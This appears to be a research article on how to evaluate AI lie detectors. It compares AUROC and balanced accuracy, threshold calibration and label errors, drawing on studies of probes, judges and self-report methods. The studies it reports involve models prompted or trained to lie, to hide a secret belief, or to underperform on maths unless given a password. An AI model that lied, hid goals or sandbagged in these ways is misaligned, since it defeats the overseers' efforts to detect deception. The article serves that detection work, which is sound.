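The AUROC is 0.854 in all three rows. The threshold in the second row works as intended, since a user who can tolerate few false accusations may be happy to catch only a fifth of the lies, despite the low balanced accuracy. In the third row, the detector fails because the new replies have lower scores overall. A change of topic or writing style, or further training of the model, could cause this shift.

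EleutherAI doesn't say how the organisers set the thresholds for their baselines, so either explanation could apply to the DYL probe. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, changing one setting shifted the scores relative to a fixed threshold of 0.5, but this changed F1 by only 0.016. Technical mistakes can also damage the order of the scores. When the researchers accidentally ran their probes at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

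### Two probes that swap places

The six baselines rank in the same order under both metrics, except that two probes swap second and third place.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.644 | 0.538 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.632 | 0.555 |

These are averages over six combinations of dataset and model family. The follow-up probe leads on balanced accuracy because of one combination, Qwen on Iris, where it scored 0.818 and the mean probe 0.635. Over the other five, the mean probe averages 0.518 and the follow-up probe 0.503. The follow-up probe also ranked the Qwen replies better, but its AUROC was only 0.039 higher, so most of its advantage there came from a more suitable threshold.

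The mean probe's 0.012 lead on AUROC could be due to chance. If each combination had 400 replies, half of them lies, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.015, which is larger than the lead. The contest results therefore don't establish which probe is better. A user who planned to monitor only Qwen would choose the follow-up probe on either metric.

A good score on any of these metrics may also have little to do with lying. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." That reply is a lie only for the first 60. Three judges separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Predicting lies from whether a judge could answer the question worked even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The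 judges probably used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, which works only while the two models know similar things.

### Models prompted to lie and models trained to lie

The UK AI Security Institute has published results under both metrics for a much larger set of models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

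They also trained 13 models to hide something. One, for example, believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The belief appears in its reasoning, which the researchers treat as evidence that the denial is a lie.

Three of the detectors need access to the model's activations or output probabilities:

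- The Apollo probe learns to tell the model's activations under instructions to be honest from its activations under instructions to deceive, using short statements of fact.
- The DYL probe reads the activations at the point where the model answers "did you lie in the last message?"
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions after the reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

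Cooney and colleagues set the threshold for each of these detectors so that it flagged 1% of a model's replies to Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests. The table gives their median results for prompted and trained lies. The last two columns show how much of each detector's margin over chance disappeared.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Margin lost, balanced accuracy | Margin lost, AUROC |
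|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 | 94% | 39% |
| DYL | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 | 52% | 32% |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 | 100% | 72% |

All three detectors have a lower AUROC on trained lies than on prompted ones. Their scores therefore separate trained lies less well, and poor thresholds can't be the whole explanation. The size of the fall depends heavily on the metric, especially for Apollo, which drops almost to chance on balanced accuracy but keeps most of its margin over chance on AUROC.

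Cooney and colleagues conclude that DYL retains the most signal of the three. DYL does have the highest balanced accuracy, but its AUROC on trained lies is the same as Apollo's. By the formula above, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 must have some threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65, which is the balanced accuracy DYL achieved. Much of Apollo's disadvantage therefore comes from its threshold.

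An auditor may still be right to prefer DYL. Choosing a better threshold for Apollo would require labelled lies from the model under audit, which an auditor who suspects a hidden goal won't have. Balanced accuracy at the Alpaca threshold measures how well the detector would work for the auditor today, while AUROC indicates how well it might work with a better-calibrated threshold.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting score. The paper describes the prompted figures as results for the same models, but they don't match its list of individual results. In that list, DYL scores 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models from which the researchers made all 13 trained liars. From those scores, its balanced accuracy fell by about 0.25 instead of 0.16. Unrelated Questions scores only 0.76 and 0.80 on the same two models, so its fall was smaller than the table shows.

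To find out whether training caused the decline, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt. DYL did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90. Apollo had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. Training therefore seems to have caused DYL's decline, while Apollo has trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it.

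The fourth detector, a judge that reads the model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. This overstates its performance, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. The judge gives a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers count 8 or more as a lie, a cut-off they did not tune. On four older models that don't write out separate reasoning, its balanced accuracy on prompted lies was only 0.52 to 0.60. The judge may have had too little evidence, or it may have scored many of these lies higher than honest answers but still below 8. AUROCs would help distinguish these explanations, but the list of individual results doesn't include them.

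Newer probes are better at ranking lies above honest replies from the same kinds of models trained to lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) report AUROCs of at least 0.81 on six of the seven kinds, but only 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. They tested only lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's reasoning, which probably makes the labels more reliable but may leave out the hardest cases.

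### A threshold error that AUROC would not show

Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration fault in the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) that introduced the Apollo probe. That study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging 1% of ordinary replies.

The probe scores each token and averages the scores over the reply. The threshold should therefore have been the value that 1% of the reply averages exceeded. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and took the value that 1% of them exceeded. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

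Short replies may explain why the pooled threshold was too low. A two-word reply with a high average counts as much as any other reply when replies are ranked, but it contributes only two tokens to a pool of thousands. The error changed only the threshold, so it would not have affected the AUROC. Using only AUROC would have avoided the false 96%, but it would not have shown how many lies the probe catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

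### Why two Anthropic studies chose AUROC

Anthropic has published two studies that use AUROC as their main metric. One of them, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), compares detectors in five settings where Claude models lie. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to intend harm. Asking each model to rate its own replies for falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Extra honesty training combined with a special prompt raised the average to 0.88.

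The ratings run from 0 to 100, and an appendix reports balanced accuracy with a threshold of 50 in every setting. Wang and colleagues say their main metrics are good enough for comparing techniques but do not directly show whether a technique is useful in practice.

To get closer to that question, they ran their detectors on Claude's replies to ordinary requests. Most of the detectors flagged around 5% of the replies. Some of those flags were correct because the replies contained inaccuracies, so the rate of false alarms is uncertain. That rate matters when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest replies. It would flag 80 lies and 495 honest replies, so only 14% of its flags would be right, even though its balanced accuracy would be 0.875.

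In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than simply asking the model. The researchers chose AUROC over accuracy because a badly placed threshold can lower accuracy even when the scores rank responses well.

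Half of the test replies were lies, so accuracy and balanced accuracy would have been the same, and unequal classes, the usual objection to accuracy, were not a reason to choose AUROC. Using AUROC strengthens the negative result, because a poor threshold can't explain a low AUROC, but it weakens the positive result, because an AUROC of 0.95 doesn't show that a threshold chosen in advance would work.

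Studies that use different metrics are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues' simple baseline and Cooney and colleagues' judge both score 0.82, but the first figure is an AUROC and the second is a balanced accuracy. An AUROC of 0.82 guarantees only that some threshold gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.70.

### When marking errors get into the labels

All three metrics compare the detector's output with labels, and a matcher can introduce errors into those labels. Suppose a researcher uses a matcher to label replies from a model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia. If the model answers correctly in unexpected wording, a missed match causes the honest reply to be labeled a lie. If the model writes "Sydney, not Canberra", a substring check finds "Canberra" and labels the lie honest. The matcher can also make errors earlier, when it checks what the model believes. A false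 match at that stage makes the model appear to know something it doesn't, so a later mistake looks like a lie.

Wang and colleagues avoided one version of this problem. They trained a model to do badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password. They used a judge to label the model's solutions instead of checking the final answers, because some solutions contained false statements but still ended with the right answer. If they had checked only the final answers, they would have scored a detector as wrong for correctly flagging those solutions.

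Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies using simple rules, such as whether a model's answer moved towards the user's opinion, then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information. About 25% of the labels changed. The rules had labelled too many answers as lies in the sycophancy tests, because a model sometimes changes its answer at random, and the rules counted every random change towards the user's view as a lie. GPT-5's labels often agreed better with the researchers' own reading of a sample, but the researchers say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

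The answer key can be wrong too. Cooney and colleagues examined a part of Liars' Bench in which models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, and had another model check the answers marked as correct. The checking model disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score a balanced accuracy of (0.87 + 0.66)/2, or about 0.77. That figure is probably too low, because the checking model makes mistakes and a wrong answer key doesn't always reverse the label.

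An invented example shows how label errors affect each metric. A test has 900 honest replies and 100 lies. The detector correctly classifies 90% of the honest replies and 80% of the lies, and its AUROC is 0.93. The label errors do not depend on the detector's verdicts or scores.

| Labels | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.930 |
| 45 honest replies labelled as lies | 0.854 | 0.741 | 0.797 |
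| 20 lies labelled as honest | 0.878 | 0.842 | 0.921 |

Mislabelling 5% of the honest replies as lies lowers the detector's balanced accuracy by 11 points, while mislabelling 20% of the lies as honest lowers it by less than one. The 45 mislabelled honest replies make up 31% of the 145 replies labelled as lies. The detector flags 80 real lies and about 4.5 of the mislabelled replies, so its measured recall on lies falls from 80% to 58%. The 20 mislabelled lies make up only 2% of the 920 replies labelled honest.

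AUROC gives no protection against these errors. If c is the share of labelled lies that are really honest, and d is the share of labelled honest replies that are really lies, then

measured value = 0.5 + (1 − c − d) × (true value − 0.5)

The same formula holds for balanced accuracy and AUROC, so label errors shrink both margins over chance by the same factor. With 45 honest replies mislabelled as lies, that factor is 100/145, or 0.69. Accuracy falls less because it gives little weight to the small class of lies.

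The difference between the two kinds of error comes mainly from the class sizes. In a test with 500 honest replies and 500 lies, mislabelling 5% of the honest replies would lower balanced accuracy by less than two points, and mislabelling 20% of the lies would lower it by about six. Matching errors on honest replies are therefore especially risky when lies are rare.

Errors that aren't random can raise the scores instead. Suppose the detector had flagged all 45 of the mislabelled honest replies, perhaps because their unusual wording caused errors in both the detector and the matcher. Accuracy would rise to 0.935 and balanced accuracy to 0.905, both above their true values. The risk is greatest when similar models provide the labels and the verdicts. Wang and colleagues, for example, used Claude judges to label replies in several settings and Claude models to detect the lies. The labelling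 judges had extra information about what the model knew, which should reduce shared errors but may not remove them.

When lies are rare and only a few replies can be checked by hand, it is best to check those that the matcher labelled as lies. In the example with 45 mislabelled honest replies, someone who read 50 of the 145 replies labelled as lies would expect to find about 15 honest replies.
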